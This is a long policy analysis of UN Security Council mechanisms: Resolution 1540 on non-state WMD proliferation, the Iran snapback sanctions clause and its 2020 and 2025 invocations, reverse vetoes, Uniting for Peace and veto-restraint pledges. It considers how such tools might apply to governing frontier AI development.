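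The last definition limits the scope of the whole resolution. Neither a government's own weapons laboratory nor a private contractor that builds missiles under a government licence counts as a non-state actor. A state can therefore exempt an activity from the prohibition by authorising it. If the Council copied this wording for AI, a company with a government licence to train large models could claim the same exemption.

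Other important words have no definition. Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* points out that each state decides for itself what counts as an "appropriate" and "effective" law. That made the resolution easier to accept but makes a breach harder to prove.

The Council set up a committee of all 15 of its members to follow progress, with help from a group of experts. France's delegate told the Council that the committee would take all its decisions unanimously, which in effect gives each elected member a veto there too. The committee was to last no more than two years, but the Council kept extending it, including for ten years in 2011. After two short extensions, the Council voted unanimously on 30 November 2022 to continue the committee until 30 November 2032. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes the negotiations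 over that last extension as difficult, though they took only about two weeks from Mexico's first draft to the vote.

The 2032 end date applies to the committee and its experts, but the duties have no end date. If a permanent member vetoed the next renewal, the monitoring would stop and the law would stay in place, much as happened when Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel in 2024.

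### How the sponsors won fifteen votes

President George W. Bush asked for Resolution 1540 in a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003. According to Arms Control Today, the American government took nearly three months to write a draft, another three to persuade the other permanent members and one more to win over the rest of the Council. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, confirms that the draft circulated among the five permanent members for months from December before anyone else joined the debate. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how a plan for countering proliferation narrowed into a code of conduct that the five could accept.

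On 22 April 2004 the Council held an open debate in which states without a seat could speak. Varadarajan (2004), in *India, Pak join forces against US move on N-proliferation*, reported that India and Pakistan both denied that the Council had any right to make UN members pass domestic laws. Pakistan had a seat on the Council that year. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, its ambassador, Munir Akram, argued that the threat was not imminent and that existing treaties already covered it. He also said that a body in which five nuclear powers held vetoes was the wrong one to oversee nuclear disarmament.

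Pakistan was in an awkward position because the Khan affair had embarrassed it and because it had nuclear weapons but had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises only the five permanent members as nuclear-weapon states. As an elected member, Pakistan could not veto the draft, so its best course was to bargain over the wording. It had some leverage because the Americans wanted a unanimous vote before May, when Pakistan would take over the Council's presidency.

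The sponsors revised the text three times. The main changes appear in Arms Control Today and in Akram's speech after the vote, which is in the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004).

| Objector | Worry | Change |
|---|---|---|
| China | The text might endorse an American-led coalition that intercepted suspicious cargo | The sponsors replaced "interdiction" with "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking" |
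| Pakistan | Other governments might use the text to reopen the Khan affair | The word "henceforth" showed that the resolution applied only to the future |
| Pakistan | The text might press it to join the NPT | Passages on carrying out treaties now covered only states that had joined them |
| Pakistan | States might read the whole text as binding | The sponsors grouped the binding paragraphs together, each beginning with "decides" |
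| Germany and others | The draft ignored disarmament | The preamble now mentioned it |

A year after the invasion of Iraq, several governments also feared that the United States would treat the resolution as permission to use force. Britain assured them that the text was not about coercion. Germany's ambassador, Gunter Pleuger, who chaired the meeting, said that any enforcement would need a further Council decision. The day after the vote, an American official told Arms Control Today that the resolution was the toughest mandate the UN could give.

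These concessions limited what the resolution could do to states, especially Pakistan, but left the duties to police private actors almost intact. All 15 members voted yes on 28 April, but they disagreed about whether the Council was legislating. Akram said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" and that the sponsors had promised it was not trying to. Spain was one of those sponsors, but its delegate said at the same meeting that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community". Brazil still saw no need to put the whole text under Chapter VII.

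India had no seat on the Council and so could not vote. The day before the Council adopted the draft, India's ambassador sent it the *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (Nambiar, 2004). He generally supported the draft but complained that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter did not give it. He added that India would not accept outside rules on matters for its own parliament if they conflicted with its constitution or national interests.

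A year later, however, India's parliament passed a law against weapons of mass destruction that covered much of the same ground. In February 2026 India and the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) ran a course that trained more than 20 officials from nine countries in applying the resolution, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026). India never withdrew its legal objection, but it had its own reasons for wanting the controls.

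### Compliance after two decades

The committee carried out comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022 and is preparing another for 2027 (1540 Committee, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* says the 2016 review found that states had taken more measures since 2011. The committee's briefings since the 2022 review give the following figures, out of 193 member states.

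| Measure | March 2023 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| States that have submitted at least a first report | 185 | 185 (November 2025) |
| States with a voluntary national action plan | 38 | 48 (August 2025) |
| States that have named a contact point | 142 | 157 (March 2026) |

The figures for 2023 come from the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023). The later figures come from a 1540 Committee statement, the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)* and UNODA's newsletter.

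Getting 185 governments to report to a committee that most had no part in creating is a real achievement. But eight states have still sent nothing, although first reports were due in October 2004. A report also proves very little, since a government can satisfy the request by describing laws it only plans to pass. It is doubtful that states even have a duty to report, because the Council "calls upon" them to do so.

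Laws are a better measure of compliance than reports. Export controls are among the resolution's clearest requirements, yet according to UNODA's newsletter, only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have national export control legislation, 22 years after the Council ordered it. The newsletter describes this as considerable progress, and it may be, because some of these states started with nothing. In 2023 the committee's chair still called full implementation "a long-term task".

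It is also hard to tell how much of the progress the resolution caused. Some governments already had the necessary laws. Akram told the Council on the day of the vote that Pakistan met most of the requirements. Members of the chemical weapons treaty also had a separate duty to pass laws against chemical weapons. The resolution probably mattered most for states that had joined few treaties or had never thought of themselves as a source of danger.

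The Council has not imposed sanctions on any state merely for failing to pass the laws. The committee relies on reminders and training, and it matches states that need help with states that offer it. By August 2025 it was handling 33 requests for assistance from 24 states. In March 2026 the Council had still not appointed the committee's chair for the year, so the United States, as that month's Council president, gave the annual briefing. Members also complained of vacancies in the committee's group of experts.

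### May the Council legislate?

The argument against Council legislation has three premises. The first is that international rules bind states because states consent to them, usually by joining a treaty. The second is that UN members gave the Council power to police particular crises, not to write general rules. The third is that the Council's 15 governments, five of them with vetoes, do not represent the other 178 UN members. If all three are right, the Council exceeds its powers when it makes general law, and the states that had no say have good reason to resent it.

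Defenders answer the premise about consent by arguing that, under Article 25, every state consented in advance to the Council's rules when it joined the UN. But prior consent covers only the kind of decision that states agreed to accept. A government in 1945 could have agreed to let the Council order it to stop trading with an aggressor without agreeing to let the Council rewrite its criminal code. Whether Article 25 covers such rules therefore depends on what the Charter lets the Council decide.

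De la Serna Galván doubts that Article 41 of the Charter covers abstract rules, because its examples are all responses to a concrete situation. She quotes another scholar, Valeria Santori, who thinks a threat to the peace must be a "real, concrete and specific emergency". When the UN Security Council resumed its open debate in April 2004, a critic of the draft made a similar but more practical point. He argued that the Council's work is temporary and immediate, so it is badly suited to making lasting arrangements that need detailed study.

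Supporters of the resolution can point to Article 39, which covers "any threat to the peace", and to Article 1, which includes prevention among the UN's purposes. Neither article mentions a particular crisis. Their case is also stronger because smugglers can choose the country with the weakest controls, so an order to one government would only move the trade elsewhere. How states apply a treaty also counts towards its meaning, and since 2004 most governments, including some that objected, have treated the duties as valid. I think the supporters have the better legal argument, though not by a wide margin.

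The complaint about representation is harder to answer. Iran's delegate, Danesh-Yazdi, objected in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation* to a global legislature that imposed duties "in a non-participatory fashion". Britain replied that the sponsors had consulted the wider UN membership to a degree that was perhaps unique. The sponsors did consult, and the text improved. But the permanent members had months with the draft while everyone else had about four weeks, and the sponsors could have skipped the consultation.

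Council legislation is also very hard to undo. A state can usually withdraw from a treaty that turns out badly, but resolution 1540 binds it for as long as it remains in the UN. Any permanent member could veto the resolution's repeal.

The sponsors' best practical argument was that treaties take too long. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a legal briefing, contrasts Resolution 1540 with the "usually slow processes of treaty-making". Governments had been negotiating a treaty against nuclear terrorism since the 1990s, for example, and finished it only in April 2005, a year after the Council acted. It came into force in 2007 and bound only the states that joined. Resolution 1540 took seven months from Bush's speech to the vote and bound every UN member at once. But it could not quickly get states to pass laws and guard their borders, as the ASEAN figure shows.

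Defenders also said the duties were narrow. Speakers in the UN Security Council's open debate broadly accepted that the existing treaties left a gap, and resolution 1540 filled it while leaving each state to choose its own laws. Paragraph 5 protects the rights of states under the weapons treaties. Algeria voted yes on the understanding that the Council was acting "on an exceptional basis" because no binding rules existed, and Pakistan hoped new treaties would soon relieve the Council of the job. These are good reasons to accept the resolution, but they would be much weaker reasons to accept a law that interfered with what governments themselves wanted to do.

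### A technology in private hands

Resolution 1540 shows that the Council can order every state to control a technology before anyone has misused it and without finding any government at fault. In 1977 the Council had treated South Africa's acquisition of arms as a threat because of who was acquiring them, but the 2004 resolution was aimed at private actors in any country.

The Council has never used binding rules of this kind to restrain the permanent members' own state programmes. Britain's ambassador said that the duties applied "without favour" to permanent members, which is true, since the United States and China must police their companies and borders like everyone else. But the resolution did not require the five to give up any nuclear weapons, and all of them kept their arsenals. Spain's delegate acknowledged that the text would not make states with such weapons disarm any faster.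 Akram explained that the Council could not enforce the five permanent members' disarmament promises because they can veto enforcement.

In 2004, hardly any government wanted private groups to own nuclear or biological weapons, so the ban itself had almost no opponents and the arguments were about its side effects. Sponsors would not have that advantage with most technologies. Private companies develop most frontier AI and so may seem natural subjects for a rule about non-state actors, but governments license, fund and buy from these companies, and count on them for economic growth and military power.

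Officials who apply resolution 1540 already deal with part of the AI supply chain. Semiconductors and AI were a central theme of a forum that Japan and the Philippines held in Manila in March 2026, partly to promote the resolution, according to UNODA's newsletter. Export controls on chips use the same licences, customs checks and lists of controlled goods that governments use to apply the resolution. The resolution covers a chip only if a treaty, a supplier arrangement or a national list controls it and it could be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery. It does not require any government to stop a company from training a model.

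## Iran and the sanctions trigger that a veto could not stop

In July 2006, the Council adopted resolution 1696, which ordered Iran to suspend nuclear work, mainly uranium enrichment, which makes fuel for power stations and, if taken further, material for bombs. Iran said its programme was peaceful and refused, and the dispute has now lasted 20 years. It led to an unusual clause called snapback, which restores earlier sanctions automatically unless the Council votes to keep them lifted.

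### From the inspectors to the Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting civilian material to weapons. If its inspectors find a breach, they tell the director-general, who tells the 35 governments on the agency's Board of Governors. The board then votes on whether the breach amounts to non-compliance. If a simple majority decides that it does, the agency's statute requires the board to report it to the Security Council. No government on the board has a veto.

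The board's vote is political and can come long after the inspectors report their technical findings. In November 2003 the agency reported that Iran had hidden a centrifuge programme for 18 years. Britain, France and Germany were then negotiating a voluntary suspension of enrichment, so the board waited. It found Iran non-compliant in September 2005, after Iran had resumed some of the suspended work. On 4 February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. China and Russia voted yes on the understanding that the Council would wait until March before acting.

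At the end of March the Council's president issued a statement asking Iran to suspend enrichment and the agency to report back in 30 days. Resolution 1696 followed on 31 July and gave Iran until the end of August to comply. Iran kept enriching, and on 23 December all 15 members voted for the first sanctions, in resolution 1737. These banned trade with Iran in sensitive nuclear and missile goods and froze the assets of named people and companies. Russia had softened the draft during the autumn, winning an exemption for a power reactor it was building at Bushehr and getting a travel ban reduced to a request for vigilance. The sanctions came more than ten months after the referral and three years after the inspectors' report.

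Resolution 1737 imposed sanctions under Article 41 but, like resolution 1696, contains no explicit determination of a threat to the peace. The members either thought the finding was implicit or preferred to leave the point vague. Nobody managed to undo the sanctions on that ground.

The board again found Iran non-compliant in June 2025, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. Iran then barred inspectors from the damaged sites. On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, and this time China and Russia voted no. Their opposition did not stop the report from reaching the Council, but the Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*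 (2026) that the Council was unlikely to act, because both countries can veto new measures and had joined Iran in a statement that the referral lacked a legal basis.

### How snapback works

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and closer inspection, and in return the other parties agreed to lift sanctions. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, told the Council that Iran would give up two thirds of its centrifuges and 98% of its enriched uranium. But Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back.

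The Council dealt with this in resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. The resolution ended the earlier sanctions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps, but it also set out how they could return. The full text, in United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), gives this procedure:

1. A state that is a participant in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". It does not have to prove its case, and no court or agency has to agree.
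2. Any Council member may then submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on that draft within 30 days of the notice.
4. If the Council has not adopted the draft, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, "in the same manner as they applied before".

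The state that gave notice can stop the process by telling the Council that Iran has resolved the issue. If sanctions return, they do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed while the sanctions were lifted, provided the business was lawful at the time.

Snapback leaves the ordinary voting rule alone and changes the question that the Council votes on.

| | Ordinary sanctions vote | Snapback vote |
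|---|---|---|
| The draft would | Impose sanctions | Keep sanctions lifted |
| If the draft fails | There are no sanctions | The old sanctions return |
| A veto helps | The target | Those who want sanctions |
| To get its way, the target needs | One friendly permanent member | Nine yes votes and no veto |

Any permanent member that was a participant could therefore restore the sanctions alone, by giving notice and vetoing the draft, and no other permanent member could prevent it. The sanctions would return even if the Council did not vote, because all that matters is whether it adopts the draft. The Council could still "decide otherwise", but only through another resolution, which a permanent member could veto.

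The drafters used the same technique to protect some of Iran's nuclear trade. When a commission of the deal's participants recommended a sale, the Council approved the sale by default unless it adopted a resolution rejecting the recommendation within five working days.

Snapback was also set to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. On that date, resolution 2231 would end and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda, unless a participant had already restored the old sanctions.

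### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, in a memorandum titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation". Two years later his government wanted to extend the arms embargo on Iran, which was due to end in October 2020. When the Security Council voted on 14 August, only the United States and the Dominican Republic supported the extension. Russia and China voted against it, and the other 11 members abstained.

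Six days later the United States gave notice under the snapback clause. In a legal argument that the United Nations (2020) circulated to members, the American government claimed a "fixed right" to do so because the resolution named the United States as a participant. It argued that the deal was only a political arrangement, and that leaving it could not change the wording of a binding resolution.

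Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that a state that had announced the end of its participation was no longer a participant. Russia had already cited the principle, from the International Court of Justice's Namibia opinion, that a party that disowns its obligations under a relationship cannot keep the rights that come with it. Indonesia, which held the presidency, said it could not take the matter further because members disagreed. The Council never voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted.

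The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back. Hardly any other government accepted this, and the Secretary-General said he would not act while the legal position remained uncertain. President Biden's government withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

The American argument was a reasonable reading of the list of names, but it did not fit well with the word "participant". No court decided the question. The attempt failed because the other governments and the UN Secretariat acted as if the clause had not been triggered. Even an automatic clause evidently takes effect only if people accept that it was validly triggered.

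### The European notice of 2025

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal and so had a much stronger claim to be participants. By 2025 Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for years, which China and Russia blamed on the American withdrawal. The three governments offered to support extending resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with its uranium stockpile and returned to negotiations. They had to hurry, because their right to use snapback would expire on 18 October and Russia was to hold the Council's presidency that month.

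They gave notice on 28 August. South Korea held the Council's presidency in September, and the Council voted on a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief on the 19th. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Because the draft had too few yes votes to pass anyway, the British, French and American votes against it did not count as vetoes.

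Russia and China then proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months to give diplomacy more time. That draft failed on 26 September by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Afterwards, Russia's delegate told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

The thirtieth day ended the next evening, New York time. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored and put the sanctions list back online (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*), neither of which it had done in 2020.

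Russia maintains that the sanctions never returned. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate argued in March 2026 that the old sanctions resolutions lost their force in 2015 and that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. This argument is not enough by itself, because resolution 2231 provides that the old measures can apply again and that, if they do, the resolution does not expire in October. The dispute therefore depends on whether the European notice was valid.

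Russia and China have two better arguments against the notice. One, made in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated that summer, is that a participant must first take its complaint through the deal's own dispute procedure. The three governments replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020, according to a December report by the Secretary-General (United Nations, 2025). The other is that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and so could not rely on it. In October 2023, for instance, they kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift, citing Iran's violations.

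The resolution's wording supports the Europeans. It requires only that a participant believe there has been a significant breach of the deal, and it "encourages" participants to use the deal's dispute procedure first but does not require them to. The complaint that the Europeans had stopped keeping the deal themselves is more serious, since a government should not benefit from a deal it has stopped keeping, but Iran had broken the limits first and by far more. Most Council members sided with the Europeans, as did the Secretariat. Russia and China are not obliged to agree, and no court is likely to settle the matter.

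### What anyone has enforced since

The restored measures are severe on paper. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, prohibit arms deals with Iran and target its ballistic missile programme. Resolution 1737 again orders Iran to suspend all enrichment. The European Union brought back its own matching sanctions within two days, and Japan and Turkey also froze assets. These governments enforce the measures through their own laws, so they need no further decision from the Council.

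The Council's own oversight bodies have barely functioned. Snapback revived the committee that oversees the sanctions and authorised a panel of experts to investigate violations. But the committee acts by consensus, so Russia and China can block almost everything it does. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how they opposed an American request to update the sanctions list in April and rejected the Secretariat's candidates for the panel. The committee had no chair, so the United States took on the job while it held the Council's presidency in March. Russia and China then objected to its draft report.

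They could not stop the Council from meeting, because a vote on the agenda is procedural and no veto applies. In both March and June, the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold the committee's briefing. But the dispute also delayed the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees, including the one on resolution 1540. In August, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reported that members had still not agreed on committee leaders for the year.

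The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. Nine days earlier, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to renew it, which had 11 votes in favour. The veto had limited effect because the panel had never had any members. The Council could not reach the consensus it needed to appoint them (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

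Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group that favours pressure on Iran, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments managed to recreate the panel, which they did not. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that France suggested a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments set up after Russia ended the North Korea panel. Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that two weeks later the United States was also pressing for a new multilateral body. A team outside the UN could publish evidence, but Russia and China would have no duty to cooperate with it.

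The veto did not end states' duties under the sanctions. Britain told the General Assembly on 1 October that the sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every UN member, as *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force Despite Panel* (2026) reports. But the United States accuses Russia of breaching the old resolutions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 and repeatedly acquiring Iranian missiles, according to an editorial by VOA, the American government's broadcaster. The United States is not a neutral source, and no UN panel exists to check the claim. However, Russia denies that the sanctions exist, so it would have little reason to refuse such trade.

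The effect of the restored sanctions on Iran's economy is very hard to measure, because the United States had already imposed heavy sanctions of its own and has been at war with Iran since February 2026. The UN measures probably matter most to banks, shippers and insurers in countries that had ignored the American sanctions but take Council decisions seriously.

### Iraq and the reverse veto

If the restored sanctions on Iran are valid, they have no end date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Lawyers call a permanent member's power to keep a measure in force this way a reverse veto.

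The problem became notorious over Iraq. The Council imposed a near-total trade embargo in August 1990 to force Iraq out of Kuwait, and kept it in place after the war. Under Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its banned weapons. Any permanent member could therefore keep the ban in place by vetoing that decision.

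By the mid-1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the embargo, and the suffering of ordinary Iraqis alarmed many governments. The United States suspected Iraq of hiding weapons, at first with good reason, since inspectors kept uncovering concealed work. But in 1997 President Clinton suggested that the sanctions would last as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power, a condition that was not in the resolution. An Iraqi official could reasonably conclude that disarming would not end the sanctions. From 1996 the Council let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, but it lifted the general embargo only in May 2003, after the United States and Britain had invaded.

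Governments that had voted for the embargo on Iraq in 1990 had not expected it to last nearly 13 years. France and others began to insist on expiry dates, so that sanctions would lapse unless the Council voted to renew them. The Council imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea in May 2000, and it lapsed a year later. The Council set similar limits for sanctions on the Taliban, on Liberia and on diamonds from Sierra Leone.

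If sanctions have an expiry date, a permanent member that wants to end them can veto their renewal, while one that wants to keep them cannot do so alone. In general, one permanent member can secure whatever outcome the resolution sets for a deadlock. Sanctions with no end date continue, those with an expiry date stop, and under snapback, lifted sanctions return. The Council has never settled on one approach, and many of its sanctions still have no end date.

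The Europeans had to act by October 2025 because resolution 2231 had a ten-year limit, but the sanctions they restored have no end date. The committee has no fixed term either, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. The expert panel was limited to one year, so Russia and China could end it by vetoing its renewal, even though they could not end the sanctions.

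### What a similar clause would need

Snapback can bypass a later veto only because no permanent member vetoed the resolution that created it. Russia and China voted for the clause in 2015, when Iran had accepted the deal and all three wanted the sanctions lifted. The clause was a condition of lifting them, and it would expire in ten years. Russia's ambassador at the time praised the resolution's "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements. Neither Russia nor China would have accepted the same clause in 2025, so the time to negotiate one is before anyone knows whom it will be used against.

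The clause also needs an agreed set of measures to restore. Resolution 2231 could bring back six earlier resolutions with one sentence because the Council had negotiated from 2006 to 2010 over what they prohibited, for whom and with what exceptions. No such resolutions exist for AI, so the Council would first have to agree on the full text of a halt and then suspend it. Old measures can go out of date. The list of Iranian people and companies was already ten years old when it was restored, and the blocked request in April shows how hard the list is to change.

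Drafters could avoid some of the trouble that arose over Iran by naming the states that may give notice and saying whether a state keeps that right if it leaves the agreement. Such wording would have settled the American claim of 2020 in advance. Drafters could also give the experts the same term as the sanctions and let the Secretary-General appoint them without the Council's consent. Russia and China might have resisted that in 2015, but they had much more reason to compromise then than they do now.

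A harder choice is who should start the process. Resolution 2231 relied on a single government's belief that the deal was being broken, which is fast but invites charges of bad faith. The Council could instead have tied the automatic return of sanctions to a finding by the IAEA's board, where a majority outvoted China and Russia in September 2026. That would have made the result harder to dismiss as a European manoeuvre. It would also have put far more pressure on the board's members, who are governments too and had already waited almost two years to act on the inspectors' findings of 2003.

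None of this would make the target comply. The United Nations' footage *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK* shows Iran's ambassador saying after the September 2025 vote that his country "recognized no obligation" to implement the result. A year later, Iran was offering to readmit inspectors only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, and it said the bombing had made some sites impossible to reach safely. IAEA inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of its most highly enriched uranium since June 2025. The agency's last figure was 440.9 kilograms, potentially enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

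## Acting when the Council is blocked

Snapback works only if the Council has already agreed on sanctions that can be restored. After an ordinary veto, governments that still want to act can take the matter to the General Assembly, act with allies but without the Council's permission, claim self-defence, or use a treaty that has its own procedure for imposing duties and penalties.

### Uniting for Peace

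When the Soviet delegate returned to the Council in August 1950 and could again veto resolutions about Korea, the United States turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In November the Assembly voted 52 to 5 for resolution 377, *Uniting for peace* (1950). Under it, when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly takes up the matter immediately and may recommend "collective measures". These may include armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. For a threat to the peace, the Assembly may recommend only measures short of force, such as sanctions.

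Nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members (now 97 of 193), can call an emergency special session of the Assembly, which can open within 24 hours. A request from the Council is procedural, so a permanent member that has just vetoed a draft cannot also veto sending the subject to the Assembly. United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) explains that most scholars think the threat of a veto is enough to call a session, while some insist on an actual veto. A draft then needs two-thirds of the Assembly's votes, not counting abstentions. The Assembly has opened 11 emergency sessions since 1950. The last two, on the Palestinian territories and Ukraine, remain open, and members can reconvene them without a new veto.

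A General Assembly resolution passed when the Council is blocked is only a recommendation, however large the majority. The Charter lets the Assembly discuss and recommend, and Uniting for Peace added a procedure without expanding those powers. The International Court of Justice confirmed this limit in 1962, after France and the Soviet Union had refused to pay for UN peacekeepers. It held that the Assembly may create peacekeeping forces and charge members for them, but must refer coercive action to the Council. Gaston (2026), in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*, adds that any operation the Assembly creates needs the consent of the state where it deploys. The Assembly could therefore set up a body to inspect large AI training runs, but no government would have to admit the inspectors.

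In 2004 the International Court of Justice accepted that the Council and the Assembly may consider the same matter in parallel. Diallo's worry that the Council could keep a subject from the Assembly by taking it up itself is therefore now mostly theoretical.

Two crises in the autumn of 1956 show how much an Assembly recommendation depends on who backs it. After Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, Britain and France vetoed Security Council drafts on the Suez crisis. The Assembly's first emergency session called for a ceasefire and withdrawal and created the UN's first peacekeeping force. British and French troops left by Christmas, largely because the United States had refused to support the falling pound until they did. The second session, held over the same days, condemned the Soviet invasion of Hungary and called on the Soviet Union to withdraw. Nobody was willing to put similar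 pressure on Moscow, and Soviet troops stayed in Hungary until 1991.

### What the Ukraine votes achieved

Two days after Russia's veto in February 2022, the Council voted 11 to 1 to call an emergency session of the General Assembly, its first such request in 40 years. Russia cast the only vote against, which did not block the request. The session opened on 28 February (Global Issues, *General Assembly holds emergency special session on Ukraine crisis*, 2022). On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's "aggression" and demand its withdrawal. In October, 143 states voted to reject Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions.

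One of the votes had direct legal effect. In April 2022 the Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, which it could do because it elects that body's members. In November it recommended a register of war damage, which European governments set up the following year. These steps were useful, and in the March vote the Assembly gave an authoritative answer to Russia's claim of self-defence.

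The Assembly did not recommend sanctions against Russia. The United States, the European Union and their allies imposed their own, while China and India, which had abstained in March, bought more Russian oil. Support in the Assembly also weakened. In February 2025 a resolution backing Ukraine got 93 yes votes, and the United States voted against it. A year later, according to Gaston, the Assembly was still calling for an "immediate, full and unconditional ceasefire". Its resolutions did not stop the war, and were unlikely to, because the Assembly cannot command states to act.

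### Debates after every veto

In April 2022 the Assembly also adopted resolution 76/262, *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast*, without a vote. It requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto to discuss the situation, unless an emergency session is already dealing with it. Britain, France and the United States were among the sponsors, but China and Russia were not.

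A table in United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), updated to the end of August 2026, lists 20 vetoes under the new rule, counting a joint veto as one. Fourteen led to debates, none of which produced a resolution, and emergency sessions took up the other six. The vetoes on Iran in September and Western Sahara in October led to two more debates.

These meetings do make governments explain themselves. In the October debate on Iran, China blamed the dispute over the expert panel on the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and on strikes against Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). In November, Russia's delegate defended the veto as a "mechanism of deterrence and correction", according to The North Africa Post's *UN General Assembly Debate on Russian Veto Draws Broad Backing*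 (2026). That article openly favors Morocco's side of the Western Sahara dispute.

There is little evidence that having to explain a veto discourages members from casting one. In March 2025, when the General Assembly debated Russia's vetoes on Ukraine, its president, Philémon Yang, said that vetoes had become more frequent since 2022, according to a United Nations meeting summary. The increase does not prove that the debates have no effect, because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza produced more contested drafts. But no permanent member has said that the rule changed its vote.

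Governments could do more with the General Assembly debates that follow a veto. After the veto on the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, invited members to propose resolutions. The Assembly adopted none, which Gaston calls a possible "missed opportunity". In *Beyond the Veto*, published in November, she urges the Assembly to preserve the work of the Western Sahara mission, which is now closing. There is a precedent from 1960, when the Council was divided over the UN force in the Congo and an emergency session of the Assembly reaffirmed the force's mandate.

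### Promises not to veto

Support for the French and Mexican pledge on mass atrocities grew quickly in 2026. Eleven African states joined in May, raising the total from 107 to 118, according to AFP's *France says 11 more countries back limiting vetoes at UN Security Council*. Other African governments held back because they feared the pledge would replace a wider reform giving Africa better representation on the Council. AFP's *UK joins call for limiting UN Sec. Council vetoes* (2026) reports that the pledge had 128 backers by 21 September, including Britain, which had previously supported only the separate code of conduct. That left France one state short of the 129 it wanted before seeking an Assembly resolution, which would be non-binding.

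The code of conduct is no firmer. Under its text, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 14 December 2015 from the Permanent Representative of Liechtenstein* (2015), supporters should take full account of the Secretary-General's warnings about atrocities, but each supporter decides for itself whether a draft resolution is "credible", and so whether the promise applies.

The United States made a vaguer promise in September 2022, when President Biden told the Assembly that permanent members should use the veto only in "rare, extraordinary situations". The promise did not last. United Nations University lists eight American vetoes over the next three years, six of them under Biden. Governments are least likely to keep such a pledge when they badly want to veto a resolution, which is the only time the pledge is needed.

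### Kosovo and "illegal but legitimate"

Governments can also act together without asking any UN body. Economic pressure is often lawful, because a state is generally free to decide whom it trades with unless a treaty says otherwise. The Western sanctions on Russia, for example, did not need the Council's approval. Article 2(4) of the Charter, however, prohibits the use of force, and the two working exceptions are authorisation by the Council and self-defence.

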